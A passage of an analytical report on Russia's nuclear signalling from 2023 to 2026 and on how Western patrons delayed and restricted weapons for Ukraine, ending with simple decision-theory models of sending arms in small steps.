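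### Belarus, New START and the exercises of 2024

In 2023, Russian officials still talked about nuclear weapons when Western governments discussed F-16 fighters or depleted-uranium shells for Ukraine, but with much less urgency than before. Russia put more effort into changing its treaty commitments and nuclear deployments.

On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections had already lapsed during the pandemic, and the suspension also stopped the exchange of data that helped each side check the other, so Washington knew less about Russia's forces. Moscow said it would keep to the treaty's limits and did not announce any increase in its forces.

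On 25 March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. Lukashenko had removed Belarus's non-nuclear status from its constitution in February 2022, and in June 2022 Putin had promised him missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Putin said in June 2023 that the first warheads had arrived, but independent analysts could see only construction at a storage site, not the warheads. Loss and Westgaard (2026) write in *The Bear With The Bomb* that Russia moved some nuclear warheads to Belarus in May 2026.

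The deployment to Belarus goes beyond verbal threats because it changes where weapons are and who might have to guard them in a crisis. It is still a gesture in Perkovich's scheme, because moving warheads to storage there is different from fitting them to missiles.

In May 2024 Russia announced exercises in preparing and using tactical nuclear weapons, which it called a response to "provocative statements" by Western officials. Macron had been talking about sending troops to Ukraine, and Britain had said that Ukraine could use British weapons against targets in Russia. Crews near Ukraine practised collecting training warheads, fitting them to Iskander missiles and moving to launch positions. Belarusian forces joined a later stage. In October Putin oversaw a separate exercise of the long-range nuclear forces, with test launches from land and sea.

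The drills gave crews some practice in the steps that Perkovich would call preparation. But Russia announced them in advance, showed them on video and used dummy warheads, so they were probably a gesture. Russia did not usually publicise this kind of training, which suggests that it wanted foreign governments to watch. Such exercises also make real preparations harder to recognise.

### The new doctrine and the Oreshnik strike

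Putin signed changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, two days after news broke that Biden had allowed Ukraine to fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia. Putin had outlined the main changes eight weeks earlier, in September, although the timing of the signing made the new doctrine look like a response to Biden.

The old doctrine had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that endangered the state's existence. The new one lowered the threshold to a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also allowed a nuclear response to reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones were crossing the border on a massive scale. Under the new doctrine, Russia would treat aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear one as a joint attack by both, which plainly describes Ukraine and its backers as Moscow sees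 them.

The change in doctrine was only in wording and moved no warheads, and the doctrine permits nuclear use without ever requiring it. But because the leader's own criteria are now broader, more events can meet them, so a later threat would score higher on Perkovich's third question than the same threat would have before. Ukraine nevertheless kept sending large numbers of drones and missiles into Russia without a nuclear response, and each attack made the new wording less frightening.

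On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Pivdenmash missile factory in Dnipro. The Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile that can reach most of Europe and releases several warheads that fall separately. It can carry nuclear warheads, but those that hit Dnipro were not nuclear and apparently held little or no explosive. Putin said on television that evening that the strike was a response to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles against Russia. He claimed the right to attack military sites in the countries that supplied them.

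The missile launch was both an attack on Ukraine and a nuclear signal. Russia used a type of missile designed with nuclear war in mind, and Putin tied it to a warning aimed at Ukraine's backers. Yet Russia told the United States about the launch shortly beforehand, through a channel meant to keep either side from mistaking a missile test for an attack. A government preparing a nuclear strike would hardly have done that. Moscow evidently wanted Western leaders to think about nuclear war but did not want to start one by mistake. The launch also let Russia try the missile in combat. Russia fired another at the Lviv region, close to Poland, in January 2026.

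### From the end of New START to Medvedev's article

New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each under its own counting rules, expired in February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Perkovich suggests that this offer could count as a signal meant to relieve fear, since governments also use nuclear weapons to look responsible. The expiry removed a legal limit and did not itself add any warheads, but Russia had some undeployed warheads it could add to its missiles. In May 2023 it had about 4,500 active warheads, of which only roughly 1,700 were deployed.

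Russia's bluntest warning of 2026 concerned Kaliningrad, Russian territory on the Baltic Sea between Poland and Lithuania. At the end of September, Moscow sent NATO a diplomatic note accusing it of planning a blockade. *Russia sends nuclear warning to NATO as tensions rise in the Baltic*, a Reuters report (Bayer and Trevelyan, 2026), quotes the note as saying that Russia would be ready to use nuclear weapons if NATO countries tried to isolate the region. The note also raised the possibility of Russian strikes on "decision-making centers" in NATO countries from the start of a war.

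Putin endorsed the note at the Valdai Club on 1 October, according to ABC News' *Putin warns of using 'all weapons' in its arsenal* (2026). He said that "everything is written correctly" and that a direct attack on Kaliningrad would immediately raise the question of using every weapon Russia had. The note's demand was clear, but NATO denied planning any blockade, and Russia had lost nothing in Kaliningrad and had no need to act at once. Nuclear-capable Iskanders were already there. The note's wording was closer to an explicit threat than most of what Russia had said about Ukraine, but it concerned Russian territory and a blockade that did not exist.

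NATO told Russia to stop making nuclear threats. Its secretary general, Mark Rutte, said he did not take Russia's warning seriously, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 157 · Kaliningrad* (2026). The alliance kept its yearly nuclear exercise on schedule for mid-October, according to National Security News' *NATO presses ahead with nuclear exercise despite Russia's warning* (2026).

In the same Valdai appearance, Putin also presented himself as trying to prevent a nuclear war. He warned that retaliation upon retaliation "leads to a fatal point of no return", according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026). The state news agency RIA Novosti's *Путин призвал избегать применения ядерного оружия* (2026) reported that he compared nuclear weapons to a gun on the wall, which will go off, so everyone must take care not to fire it. Such an appeal can frighten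 people as effectively as a threat, and it is easier to defend abroad. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) judged that he did not want a nuclear war but was raising the threat of one to bully others.

On 19 November Putin, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits them only to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Trump raised the idea of cutting arsenals at the summit, according to Open Magazine's *A nuclear war cannot be won* (2026), but the declaration contains no limits on forces. It also does not mention Ukraine.

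Russia's record gives little reason to rely on its statements that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." It signed a joint statement containing those words in January 2022, seven weeks before the invasion. Russian leaders repeated the idea in August 2022, during a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but resumed their nuclear threats in September.

Four days later, on 23 November, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, published an article on nuclear weapons in the Moscow Journal of International Law. He argued that Russia had the right, and in some cases the duty, to use every means it had, including nuclear weapons, to protect its security. According to *Државни суверенитет и нуклеарно оружје*, a report on the article in the Serbian journal Nova srpska politička misao, he said that a Western delivery of nuclear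 weapons to Kyiv would force Moscow to use its own preventively.

Medvedev cited the International Court of Justice for legal support, according to Belkin's (2026) report for Russian state television, *Медведев обосновал возможное применение ядерного оружия международным правом*. In a 1996 opinion, the court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war. It said it could not decide whether nuclear use would be lawful when a state's very survival was at stake, which does not amount to permission, and Ukraine's drones do not threaten Russia's survival.

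Medvedev cannot order a launch, and his article only alluded to nuclear use. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks the Kremlin uses him to frighten Western governments, in this case into making Ukraine stop its drone and missile strikes on Russia. Skuratov (2026) summarises this assessment in *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* and highlights Medvedev's concession that, although Ukraine and the West had already created situations in which Russia's doctrine allowed nuclear use, Moscow had not yet seen a "direct necessity" for it.

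## Which weapons Ukraine was refused, when it got them, and under what limits

Ukraine eventually received most of the weapon types that its patrons first withheld. By early December 2026, it had received all eight systems in the table below except two long-range cruise missiles, the German Taurus and the American Tomahawk. *For as Long as It Works* (Idarand 2025), a study for an Estonian defence institute, concludes, much as Stein and Allison do, that Russian threats delayed and restricted Western arms more than they stopped them.

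### The record from 2022 to 2026

The last column shows the months from the start of the full-scale invasion to the first approval by a supplying government. This overstates the delay for weapons that Ukraine requested later, but it measures all eight from the same date. Dashes mark details left open.

| System | First dated request or refusal | Stated reason for refusal | Approval | First delivery or use | Months from invasion to approval |
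|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIMARS with 80 km rockets | — | Washington refused only the longer-range missiles | Mid-2022 | Mid-2022 | 3 to 5 |
| Patriot air defence | — | — | December 2022 | — | 10 |
| Western tanks | April 2022 | Germany: danger of nuclear war. United States: the Abrams is too complicated | January 2023 | — | 11 |
| Storm Shadow | — | — | May 2023 | May 2023 | 15 |
| F-16 | March 2022, for fighter jets in general | Jets would escalate the fighting | May 2023 | 2024 | 15 |
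| ATACMS | May 2022 | It could reach Russia | By October 2023 | Longer-range version: April 2024 | 20 |
| Taurus | 2023 | Ukraine no longer needs it (2026) | None | None | None after 57 |
| Tomahawk | 2025 | Problems with supply (2026) | None | None | None after 57 |

Zelensky spent weeks in early 2022 asking NATO members for MiG-29s, Soviet-designed fighters that Ukrainian pilots already flew, but the Pentagon said they would "escalate" the fighting (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022). Poland and the United States agreed that March not to send them. *Shadow of the bomb*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations, objects that the Soviet Union supplied jets to North Korea and Vietnam while both were fighting the United States, and that Washington did not respond with nuclear threats. The comparison is imperfect, since neither war was on America's border. In May 2023, 14 months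 after the MiG refusal, Washington agreed to help Ukraine obtain F-16s, which are more capable.

HIMARS is a truck-mounted American launcher that can fire either a pod of rockets or a single ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres. On 30 May 2022, Biden said he would not send "rocket systems that strike into Russia". Washington sent the launcher in mid-2022 with rockets that fly about 80 kilometres, but not ATACMS. Because the restriction was on ammunition, Washington could have lifted it without sending more launchers. It approved ATACMS by October 2023, and Ukraine first fired the longer-range version in April 2024.

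In April 2022, Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, defended his reluctance to send heavy weapons by saying that "there must not be a nuclear war". He instead offered German tanks and infantry fighting vehicles to eastern European allies so that they could give Ukraine their Soviet-era ones. ECFR argues that these swaps only delayed the help and gave Ukraine worse equipment. At the same time, Germany was sending a modern howitzer that could potentially hit targets in Russia but refusing to send the Leopard 1, a 1970s tank with a much shorter range, and it is hard to see how a calculation of risk could have produced that choice.

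American officials had a different objection to sending their own tank, the Abrams. One called it "very complicated". They changed their position early in 2023 as part of a wider NATO effort to supply armour, according to The Washington Times (2023). The month before, the United States had given in to pressure from both sides of the Atlantic and agreed to send a battery of Patriots, which can shoot down ballistic missiles, according to the same report.

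By 2026 Ukraine's difficulty with the Patriot was getting enough missiles for it. In July Trump backed away from a possible deal on access to the system, according to Global News' *Ukraine seeks Trump’s help to get Starlink access for aiding Russia strikes* (2026). On 20 October, CBS News' *Ukraine's Zelenskyy says if Trump "cannot rein Putin in," at least clear* (2026) reported that Zelensky was asking Trump to release interceptors that European allies had already bought. An approval date can therefore overstate the help given, because a patron can approve a weapon and still leave it short of ammunition.

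Britain's defence secretary, Ben Wallace, announced on 11 May 2023 that Britain was giving Ukraine Storm Shadow cruise missiles. They can hit targets more than 250 kilometres away, about three times as far as the HIMARS rockets, according to Shephard Media's *How Ukraine's UK-supplied Storm Shadow missiles can disrupt Russian forces*. On 24 August 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed to release classified information about the missile's British parts. Janes (2026) reports that this will allow Ukraine to build the SCALP, the French version of the missile. France and Ukraine hope to have a production line by the end of the year, according to the journalist Brad Lendon.

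The Taurus has a range of about 500 kilometres. Scholz consistently refused to send it, and his successor, Friedrich Merz, had still not sent it when Zelensky raised the subject with him again on 4 October 2026. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, had said in July that Ukraine no longer needed the missile and that reliable funding mattered more, according to 24 Канал's *Україні більше не потрібні ракети Taurus* (2026). GAU's *Taurus KEPD-350* (2026), from a website that tracks aid to Ukraine, argues that recent Ukrainian operations show a continuing need. In WNYC's *U.K. will help Ukraine make long-range missiles by sharing classified tech information*, Matthew Savill of the British defence institute RUSI explains that a missile like the SCALP can destroy hardened or buried targets that slower drones cannot yet destroy. This supports GAU's view, but less strongly if Ukraine soon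 has plenty of SCALPs.

By July 2025, Trump had considered sending Ukraine Tomahawk missiles, which could reach Moscow and St Petersburg, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Коваленко (2025) in *Трамп розглядав передачу Україні ракет Tomahawk, здатних вразити Москву та Петербург*. Литвин (2025) reported in *Трамп не планує надавати Україні ракети Tomahawk* that after a tense meeting with Zelensky on 17 October, Trump had no plans to send them. In July 2026, Trump said he had told Zelensky about problems with supplying both Patriots and Tomahawks, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

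### The four questions American officials asked

Biden administration officials told the Washington Post in 2023 how they decided whether to send a weapon. According to Allison, they asked whether Ukraine needed it, whether Ukraine could use it, whether the United States had it to give, and how Russia would respond. After each delivery, they looked at what Russia had done. If it had not escalated, they asked, "can we do the next thing?"

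Officials raised different concerns about supplying weapons. The Pentagon objected to sending MiGs because of how Russia might respond. The complaint that the Abrams was complicated concerned Ukraine's ability to use it, while Trump's remarks about Patriots and Tomahawks concerned their availability. German Defense Minister Boris Pistorius argued against sending the Taurus on grounds of need.

Decisions about which weapons to send also changed during the war. The Washington Times attributes Biden's repeated changes of course partly to Ukraine's unexpected success, which made a Ukrainian victory imaginable and so made heavier weapons more valuable. Training can overcome the objection that Ukrainian forces can't use a weapon, but only after someone decides to begin it. A patron that postpones training because it has not approved a weapon can later cite the lack of trained crews as a reason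 to wait.

Russia's likely response was the hardest to judge. In the Washington Examiner's *US seeks strategy for Ukraine war that manages fear of Crimea showdown* (2023), a senior State Department official said of Putin, "I don't really, truly know what his red lines are or are not", and doubted that the department had a single view.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a government withheld a weapon for technical reasons or because it feared Russia's reaction. A government may prefer to cite a tank's fuel consumption than to admit that it fears Putin, and a technical objection dropped within weeks is suspect. But some practical objections were valid. Sending a Patriot interceptor to Ukraine leaves one fewer for everyone else, regardless of how Russia reacts.

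### Permission to strike inside Russia

The United States limited where Ukraine could fire the weapons it supplied. At first it was nervous even about attacks on occupied Crimea. Secretary of State Blinken reportedly told a group of experts in 2023 that an operation to retake the peninsula would be a red line for Russia. Washington later made clear that Ukraine could use American weapons against any military target within its internationally recognised borders, including in Crimea, but it continued to forbid their use against Russia itself.

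Ukraine had to endorse this ban in public. In February 2024, while the US Congress was holding up military funding, Zelensky said that Ukraine had no right to use its partners' weapons outside its own occupied territory and never would. Allison points out that, officially, any Russian aircraft Ukraine shot down over Russia must therefore have been hit by a Ukrainian-made weapon. International law allowed Ukraine to strike military targets in Russia in self-defence, but NATO's secretary general did not explicitly confirm this until February 2024, two years into the full-scale war.

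In May 2024 Russia opened a new offensive on the Kharkiv region from its own side of the border. Washington's ban on firing American weapons into Russia now protected the attacking forces, so Washington relaxed it. Ukraine could fire the weapons into Russia, but only close to the border near Kharkiv. By early June it had used HIMARS to destroy air defences just across the border.

Britain's foreign secretary, David Cameron, had also indicated that Ukraine could use British missiles against targets in Russia. But the Storm Shadow contains American components, and Idarand notes that Britain therefore needed Washington's consent. American caution could thus make the British missiles less useful to Ukraine. In July 2024 Britain still had not approved strikes deep inside Russia.

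In August 2024, Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region with Western armour, artillery and air defences. Ukraine's suppliers accepted the operation, although Kyiv had not warned them. Britain confirmed that Ukraine could use donated British weapons in it, initially except Storm Shadow cruise missiles. This made the rules look less consistent, because a Ukrainian crew could drive a British vehicle into Russia but could not fire a British cruise missile at an airfield there.

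In November 2024, Biden allowed Ukraine to strike Russia with ATACMS, after North Korea had sent as many as 10,000 troops to fight on Russia's side. The American presidential election was also over, and Idarand thinks such a decision would have hurt the Democrats before the vote. Britain and France made similar decisions about Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles. The ATACMS permission covered only targets connected with Russia's expected counter-offensive in Kursk.

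Russian airbases, headquarters and supply lines elsewhere remained fairly safe from anything more powerful than a Ukrainian drone. The airbases included those used by aircraft that dropped glide bombs, which have wings and can fly a long way to the front after release. Stopping those aircraft was one of Ukraine's main reasons for asking to use ATACMS in Russia. The first permission came 27 months after the invasion and the wider one after almost 33, and even the wider one gave Ukraine only part of what it wanted.

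In May 2025 Ukraine's allies disclosed that they had agreed to lift all remaining limits on range, according to a newspaper report that Allison cites. The agreement did not oblige them to supply more missiles or settle whether Washington would help with each strike. By then Trump had been delaying major arms deliveries for months in the hope of a peace deal. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, puts the delay at nine months and argues that Russia's nuclear signals had largely lost their power over Western policy by late 2025. He emphasizes Trump's mockery of Russian missile tests that October. But Trump was not persuaded by Ukraine's request for Tomahawks the same month, so his mockery does not show that he was willing to supply weapons Russia objected to.

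Private companies can also set limits. In July 2026 Zelensky asked Trump and other American officials to help him get Elon Musk's permission to guide strikes inside Russia with Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, *Zelenskyy asks Trump to help him get Elon Musk's OK to use*, 2026). Britain was meanwhile becoming more permissive, and in August Ukraine used British drones for deep strikes on mainland Russia for the first time, according to RUSI's *UK drones used for ‘deep strikes’ in mainland Russia for first time* (2026).

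### Limits by weapon, target, personnel and geography

Alexander George studied how rival powers improvise rules to keep a limited war from spreading. These rules can restrict the weapons, the targets, the participants, and the area of fighting. Allison sorts the limits on Western aid into these four categories. He calls the limits tacit and ad hoc because nobody negotiated them with Russia and Ukraine's backers kept changing them.

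Western governments argued mostly about which types of weapons to send Ukraine, and above all about their range, although they also sent modern tanks in fairly small numbers. Russia objected more to missiles that could strike far behind its lines than to armour. Allison connects this objection with a Russian fear, dating from the 1991 Gulf War, of falling behind in precision weapons.

Washington worried most about Ukrainian attacks on targets connected with Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two radar stations that warn Russia of incoming nuclear missiles. Russia's doctrine could be read as permitting a nuclear response to such an attack. The United States stressed that Ukraine had made the drones itself, and an American official complained that the stations had played no part in the war. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's long-range bombers.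 These are also part of Russia's nuclear deterrent, but Ukraine had a stronger justification for attacking them because Russia had used them to launch missiles at Ukraine.

American officials were also uneasy about Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian oil refineries, even though Russia had destroyed much of Ukraine's energy system. Ukraine wanted the Taurus missile partly to attack the Kerch Bridge, which links Crimea to Russia. Ukraine considers the bridge a legitimate military target because Russia uses it to supply its forces. It is also a personal project of Putin's, and Moscow encouraged Western anxiety about what would follow its destruction.

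The tightest limits have been on sending personnel. Washington opposed sending even military trainers into Ukraine. Victoria Nuland, a former senior American diplomat, explained that Russia might attack the trainers' bases and then regard NATO territory as "fair game". In the autumn of 2023 Britain's defence secretary, Grant Shapps, suggested sending instructors, and Medvedev said they would be a legal target. Macron suggested the next year that Western troops might go to Ukraine, but he won little support.

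Limits on where Ukraine could use Western weapons applied first to Crimea and then to Russia. Russia had blurred the distinction between the two by declaring Crimea and four other Ukrainian regions part of its territory. If those claims were valid, Ukraine had been firing Western weapons at Russian soil long before 2024. NATO governments have kept one geographical limit throughout the war, a ban on using their airfields to attack the Russian army.

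Most of these rules restrained only Ukraine and its backers. Russia has struck targets throughout Ukraine with almost every type of weapon it has, and has brought in North Korean soldiers. Allison describes Russia's own restraint as avoiding nuclear weapons, the open use of other weapons of mass destruction, and attacks on NATO. This restraint matters, but it has hardly hindered Russia in its fight with the Ukrainian army.

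### Where patrons chose differently

Russia threatened both Britain and Germany over cruise missiles. It told Britain that Ukrainian strikes on Russia with British weapons would entitle Russia to hit British military targets in Ukraine and elsewhere. It told Germany that if supplying the Taurus was lawful, strikes on the German factories that make it would be lawful too. Britain supplied Storm Shadow anyway and later let Ukraine fire it into Russia. Germany has withheld the Taurus for more than three years.

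Britain took this step cautiously. It gave Ukraine the missile in May 2023, but Ukraine did not fire it into Russia until November 2024. Britain also has nuclear weapons and Germany does not, so the same Russian words may have meant different things in London and Berlin. France, also a nuclear power, took a position close to Britain's.

Whether a country had nuclear weapons does not explain its position on sending Ukraine fighter jets. Early in the war, many European NATO members without nuclear weapons thought nothing should prevent the delivery of F-16s, since Russia was using its own air force with devastating effect. The United States, whose nuclear arsenal is comparable to Russia's, was among the most hesitant.

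n-tv's *Selenskyj lässt bei Wunsch nach deutschen Taurus nicht locker* (2026) reported in October that Germany had promised Ukraine another billion euros for interceptor drones and long-range weapons but was still withholding the Taurus missile. Germany is apparently willing to help Ukraine hit distant targets with other weapons, so its policy in 2026 is hard to describe as simply cautious.

Washington has also been inconsistent about the Tomahawk. In June 2026, officials said the United States was about to drop a plan to provide the missile for Germany, partly because Moscow might see it as escalatory (Orlova, 2026, *US Set To Scrap Tomahawk Missile Plan For Germany Amid Russia Escalation*). About a month later, Merz said Washington had approved a sale of Tomahawks to Germany (Euronews, 2026, *US approves sale of Tomahawk missiles to Germany, Merz says*). Ukraine still had no Tomahawks at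 that point.

### What Russia did after each step

Russia did little to retaliate against the countries that sent the first generations of weapons. By June 2023 the United States had agreed to provide HIMARS, advanced air defences, Abrams tanks and F-16s. American officials told the Washington Post that a key reason for continuing to arm Ukraine was that Putin had not carried out his promises to punish the West (*Biden shows growing appetite to cross Putin's red lines*, reprinted in The Day).

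Putin warned in February 2023 that the longer the range of Western weapons, the further Russia would have to push the threat from its borders. As Allison observes, this differed little from what Russia was already trying to do. Britain still sent Storm Shadow missiles three months later. Lavrov called the supply of F-16s "an unacceptable escalation", but Russia did not attack the countries providing them.

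After the strikes near Kharkiv in 2024, Russia warned the United States of "fatal consequences." Putin asked why Russia should not arm forces in other parts of the world that could strike sensitive Western sites. Russia then prepared to send anti-ship missiles to the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that was attacking shipping in the Red Sea. CNN reported that Russia pulled back under American and Saudi pressure. The planned shipment was closer to real retaliation against one of Ukraine's backers than most of Russia's warnings were, and the retaliation would have happened far from Ukraine.

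Putin responded to the Kursk incursion that August by announcing an "anti-terrorist" operation, but he did not sharpen his nuclear threats. Zelensky concluded that the "whole naïve, illusory concept" of Russian red lines had crumbled. In September Putin warned that long-range strikes with Western missiles would put NATO countries "at war with Russia". When Biden approved such strikes two months later, Russia published its new nuclear doctrine and fired the Oreshnik missile at Dnipro.

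Idarand thinks Russia launched the Oreshnik missile to make Washington restore its earlier restrictions, since Putin also threatened to use it against command centres in Kyiv. If so, the launch failed, because Ukraine's allies agreed within months to remove the remaining range limits.

Russia has nearly always responded militarily by attacking Ukraine, which it was already bombing, so it is hard to tell which attacks were retaliation for a weapons delivery. Russian activity against Ukraine's patrons is also hard to link to deliveries. Desyatnikov expects Russia to rely more on sabotage, cyberattacks and deniable drone flights as its nuclear threats lose force. Some of this may be punishment for arming Ukraine, but Moscow rarely admits to it, and a patron cannot easily connect a drone over an airport with a particular shipment of missiles.

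Britain's August 2026 decision on missile production drew the usual objections from Moscow. The Kremlin's spokesman accused Britain of "fanning the flame", and the Washington Examiner's *UK gives missile blueprints to Ukraine as relations with Russia collapse* reported that Moscow now considered Britain a party to the conflict. Savill, quoted in RUSI's *Burnham ups the ante in fight against Russia* (2026), thought the plan was "hardly an escalation", since Ukraine had been firing these missiles into Russia for two years. He expected the Russians to look for the factory and try to destroy it.

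## Why a patron that fears escalation sends arms in small steps

American officials treated each delivery that Russia let pass as a reason to consider the next one. In *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, Stein calls this "learning by doing". This can be sensible when nobody knows what would lead Russia to escalate, but it works only if the danger comes from the weapons themselves. It also makes Ukraine wait for weapons while the patron learns.

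### The patron's choice

Suppose a patron is deciding how much aid, *a*, to send. The aid is worth V(*a*) to the patron, but it has a probability *p*(*a*) of leading to catastrophic escalation, which would bring a loss of L. The patron chooses *a* to maximize V(*a*) − *p*(*a*)L.

The patron should keep adding aid while the benefit of the next shipment exceeds its expected loss, and stop where the two are equal. This happens when V′(*a*) = *p*′(*a*)L, where V′ is the benefit of a little more aid, *p*′ is the chance of catastrophe that it adds, and L is the loss from a catastrophe. Such a point exists only if further aid becomes less useful or more dangerous as the total grows. Otherwise the patron should send either everything it has or nothing.

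Even a tiny probability of nuclear war can decide whether a patron sends a shipment, because L, the harm from such a war, may be vast. If the patron thinks a nuclear war would be 100,000 times as bad as the next shipment is good, it should hold the shipment back if sending it would raise the chance of war by more than one in 100,000. No intelligence service can tell a risk of one in 100,000 from a risk of one in a million, so two careful officials can read the same reports and reach opposite conclusions.

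However, only the risk that the aid adds, *p*′, counts. A large war next to NATO is dangerous even if nobody sends Ukraine anything, and a Russian victory might bring new dangers. The Liberal Patriot's *Against Escalation Management* argues that Biden's finely tuned aid increased the risk of conflict it was meant to reduce. If so, *p*′ was negative for some kinds of aid, and the patron gained nothing by withholding them.

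V is also the value to the patron, not to Ukraine. Ukraine would choose more aid than its patrons would because its survival is at stake, even though a Russian nuclear weapon would most likely explode on Ukrainian territory.

Russia can reduce the aid without making the war more dangerous if it can raise the patron's estimate of *p*′. Vague red lines help it do this. Putin said of Russia's red line in 2021, "We ourselves will determine in each specific case where it will be drawn." Allison cites the analyst Nigel Gould-Davies, who thinks red lines are "nearly always soft, variable and contingent" and that a state will claim more of them when it sees that its opponent wants to restrain itself.

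### What a quiet step teaches

A patron that doubts a red line can test it by sending a few arms and watching how the adversary responds. If the adversary does not escalate, how much the patron learns depends on how likely that was even if the red line were real. The following numbers are invented.

The patron begins with a 30 per cent belief that the red line is real. If it is real, each step across it brings escalation with a probability of 10 per cent. If it is not, the probability is 0.1 per cent. A step therefore passes quietly 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 99.9 per cent of the time in the second. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the belief after *n* quiet steps is:

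(0.30 × 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (0.30 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.70 × 0.999ⁿ)

After one quiet step this is 0.270 ÷ (0.270 + 0.699), or about 28 per cent. The last column below gives the patron's estimate of the risk of taking one more step.

| Quiet steps | 0.30 × 0.9ⁿ | 0.70 × 0.999ⁿ | Belief that the line is real | Risk of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 30% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.699 | 28% | 2.9% |
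| 5 | 0.177 | 0.697 | 20% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.693 | 13% | 1.4% |

The patron's belief that the red line is real falls slowly because even a real line usually produces no escalation. It would take 36 steps without escalation to bring that belief below 1 per cent. After ten, the patron has good reason to be bolder than at the start, but the evidence is still well short of proving that the line is a bluff.

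Learning this way is also risky, because before the first step the chance that at least one of the ten would bring escalation was about 20 per cent. The patron can find out how dangerous the steps are only by taking them, unless Russia gives some warning before the catastrophe, such as moving warheads out of storage. Allison finds that Western governments did watch for physical changes in Russia's nuclear forces and gave these more weight than what Russia said. If the patron sees such a warning when it has sent only a little, it can still stop.

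Sending arms in small steps also depends heavily on what the patron counts as a quiet Russian response. Allison describes Western governments taking the next step when Russia had done nothing obviously new "beyond more brutal attacks on Ukraine". A patron could therefore judge a delivery safe for itself even if Ukrainians suffered for it.

### Eroding a boundary

Small steps may also be safer in themselves, regardless of what can be learned from them. The Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off parts of their own party "like slices of salami", according to *Salami Tactics* (2021). Schelling illustrated the method with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades about without going deeper. Soon his parents are calling to him not to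 swim out of sight, because no step differed enough from the one before to make them stop him.

Schelling explained that most commitments have unclear limits, because nobody can define in advance every act that would break them. An intruder can begin below the level that provokes a response and increase the intrusion "by imperceptible degrees". In the dispute over arms, Russia had committed itself by threatening to respond, and Ukraine's patrons were wearing that commitment down. Washington did so by increasing, in stages, the range of the missiles it sent and the depth of the strikes it allowed inside Russia. Allison quotes the Russian analyst Sergei Markov, who described the Americans as deciding to "cut these red lines into dozens of small thin red threads".

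This reasoning differs from the learning calculation, in which every step carried the same risk. If that were true, splitting one delivery into ten would raise the chance of escalation across a real red line from 10 per cent to 65 per cent. Splitting it makes the patron safer only if Russia reacts to the size or suddenness of a step, so that each small step carries much less than a tenth of the risk of the large one. Governments plausibly do react this way, since it is hard to justify a nuclear threat over a missile that flies slightly further than the last. But the evidence from Ukraine cannot show whether small steps were safer, because no patron sent everything at once.

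As a warning, Schelling also cited the Soviet Union, which built up its military presence in Cuba little by little, apparently without realising that Washington would tolerate only so much. Moscow had learned little from these quiet steps about how Washington would respond to nuclear missiles, and the result was the crisis of 1962. He suggested that a state with a vague commitment might protect it by reacting unreasonably now and then, like someone who leaves an occasional booby trap because he cannot afford a fence. Russia's Oreshnik launch in November 2024 may have been an attempt at this, though a mild one, since Russia warned Washington beforehand.

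### The cost of waiting

A weapon can lose much of its value before it arrives. While a patron debates sending a missile in public, the attacker can move aircraft out of range, spread out its ammunition, dig in or prepare to jam the missile's guidance. It may also take ground that the weapon would have helped to hold.

In another invented example, a package of arms is worth 100 units if the patron sends it all at once, but doing so carries a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe. Sending it in five equal parts lowers the total risk to 1 per cent. The attacker adapts in the meantime, so each delay takes 30 per cent off the value of whatever has not yet arrived. The five parts are then worth 20, 14, 9.8, 6.9 and 4.8 units, or about 55 in total. Small steps therefore cut the risk by two-thirds but lose about 45 per cent of the benefit.

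Whether the slow method is better depends on L, the harm the catastrophe would do. If L is 1,000 units, sending everything at once is worth 100 − 30 = 70, and the slow method is worth only about 45. If L is 3,000, sending everything at once is worth 10 and the slow method about 25. The two methods are worth the same when L is roughly 2,200. Above about 5,500, even the slow method does more harm than good, and the patron should send nothing.

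A nuclear war between Russia and NATO would surely be more than 55 times as bad as any arms package is good. A government that fears such a war and still sends weapons must therefore think that sending them raises the chance of war by far less than 1 percentage point, or that refusing to send them is dangerous too. When the added risk is that small, people debating whether Putin is bluffing pay too little attention to the benefit lost through delay.

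This loss is hard to measure in the actual war. Vandenbroeck, in *The Real Risks of Escalation in Ukraine*, reports critics' claim that swift and major transfers "might have altered the war's course at key junctures". Testing that claim would require knowing what Ukraine could have done with the weapons at the time and how Russia would have responded. But patrons could have avoided some of the delay at little risk by training crews before deciding whether to send a weapon.

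### Does more force always mean more risk?

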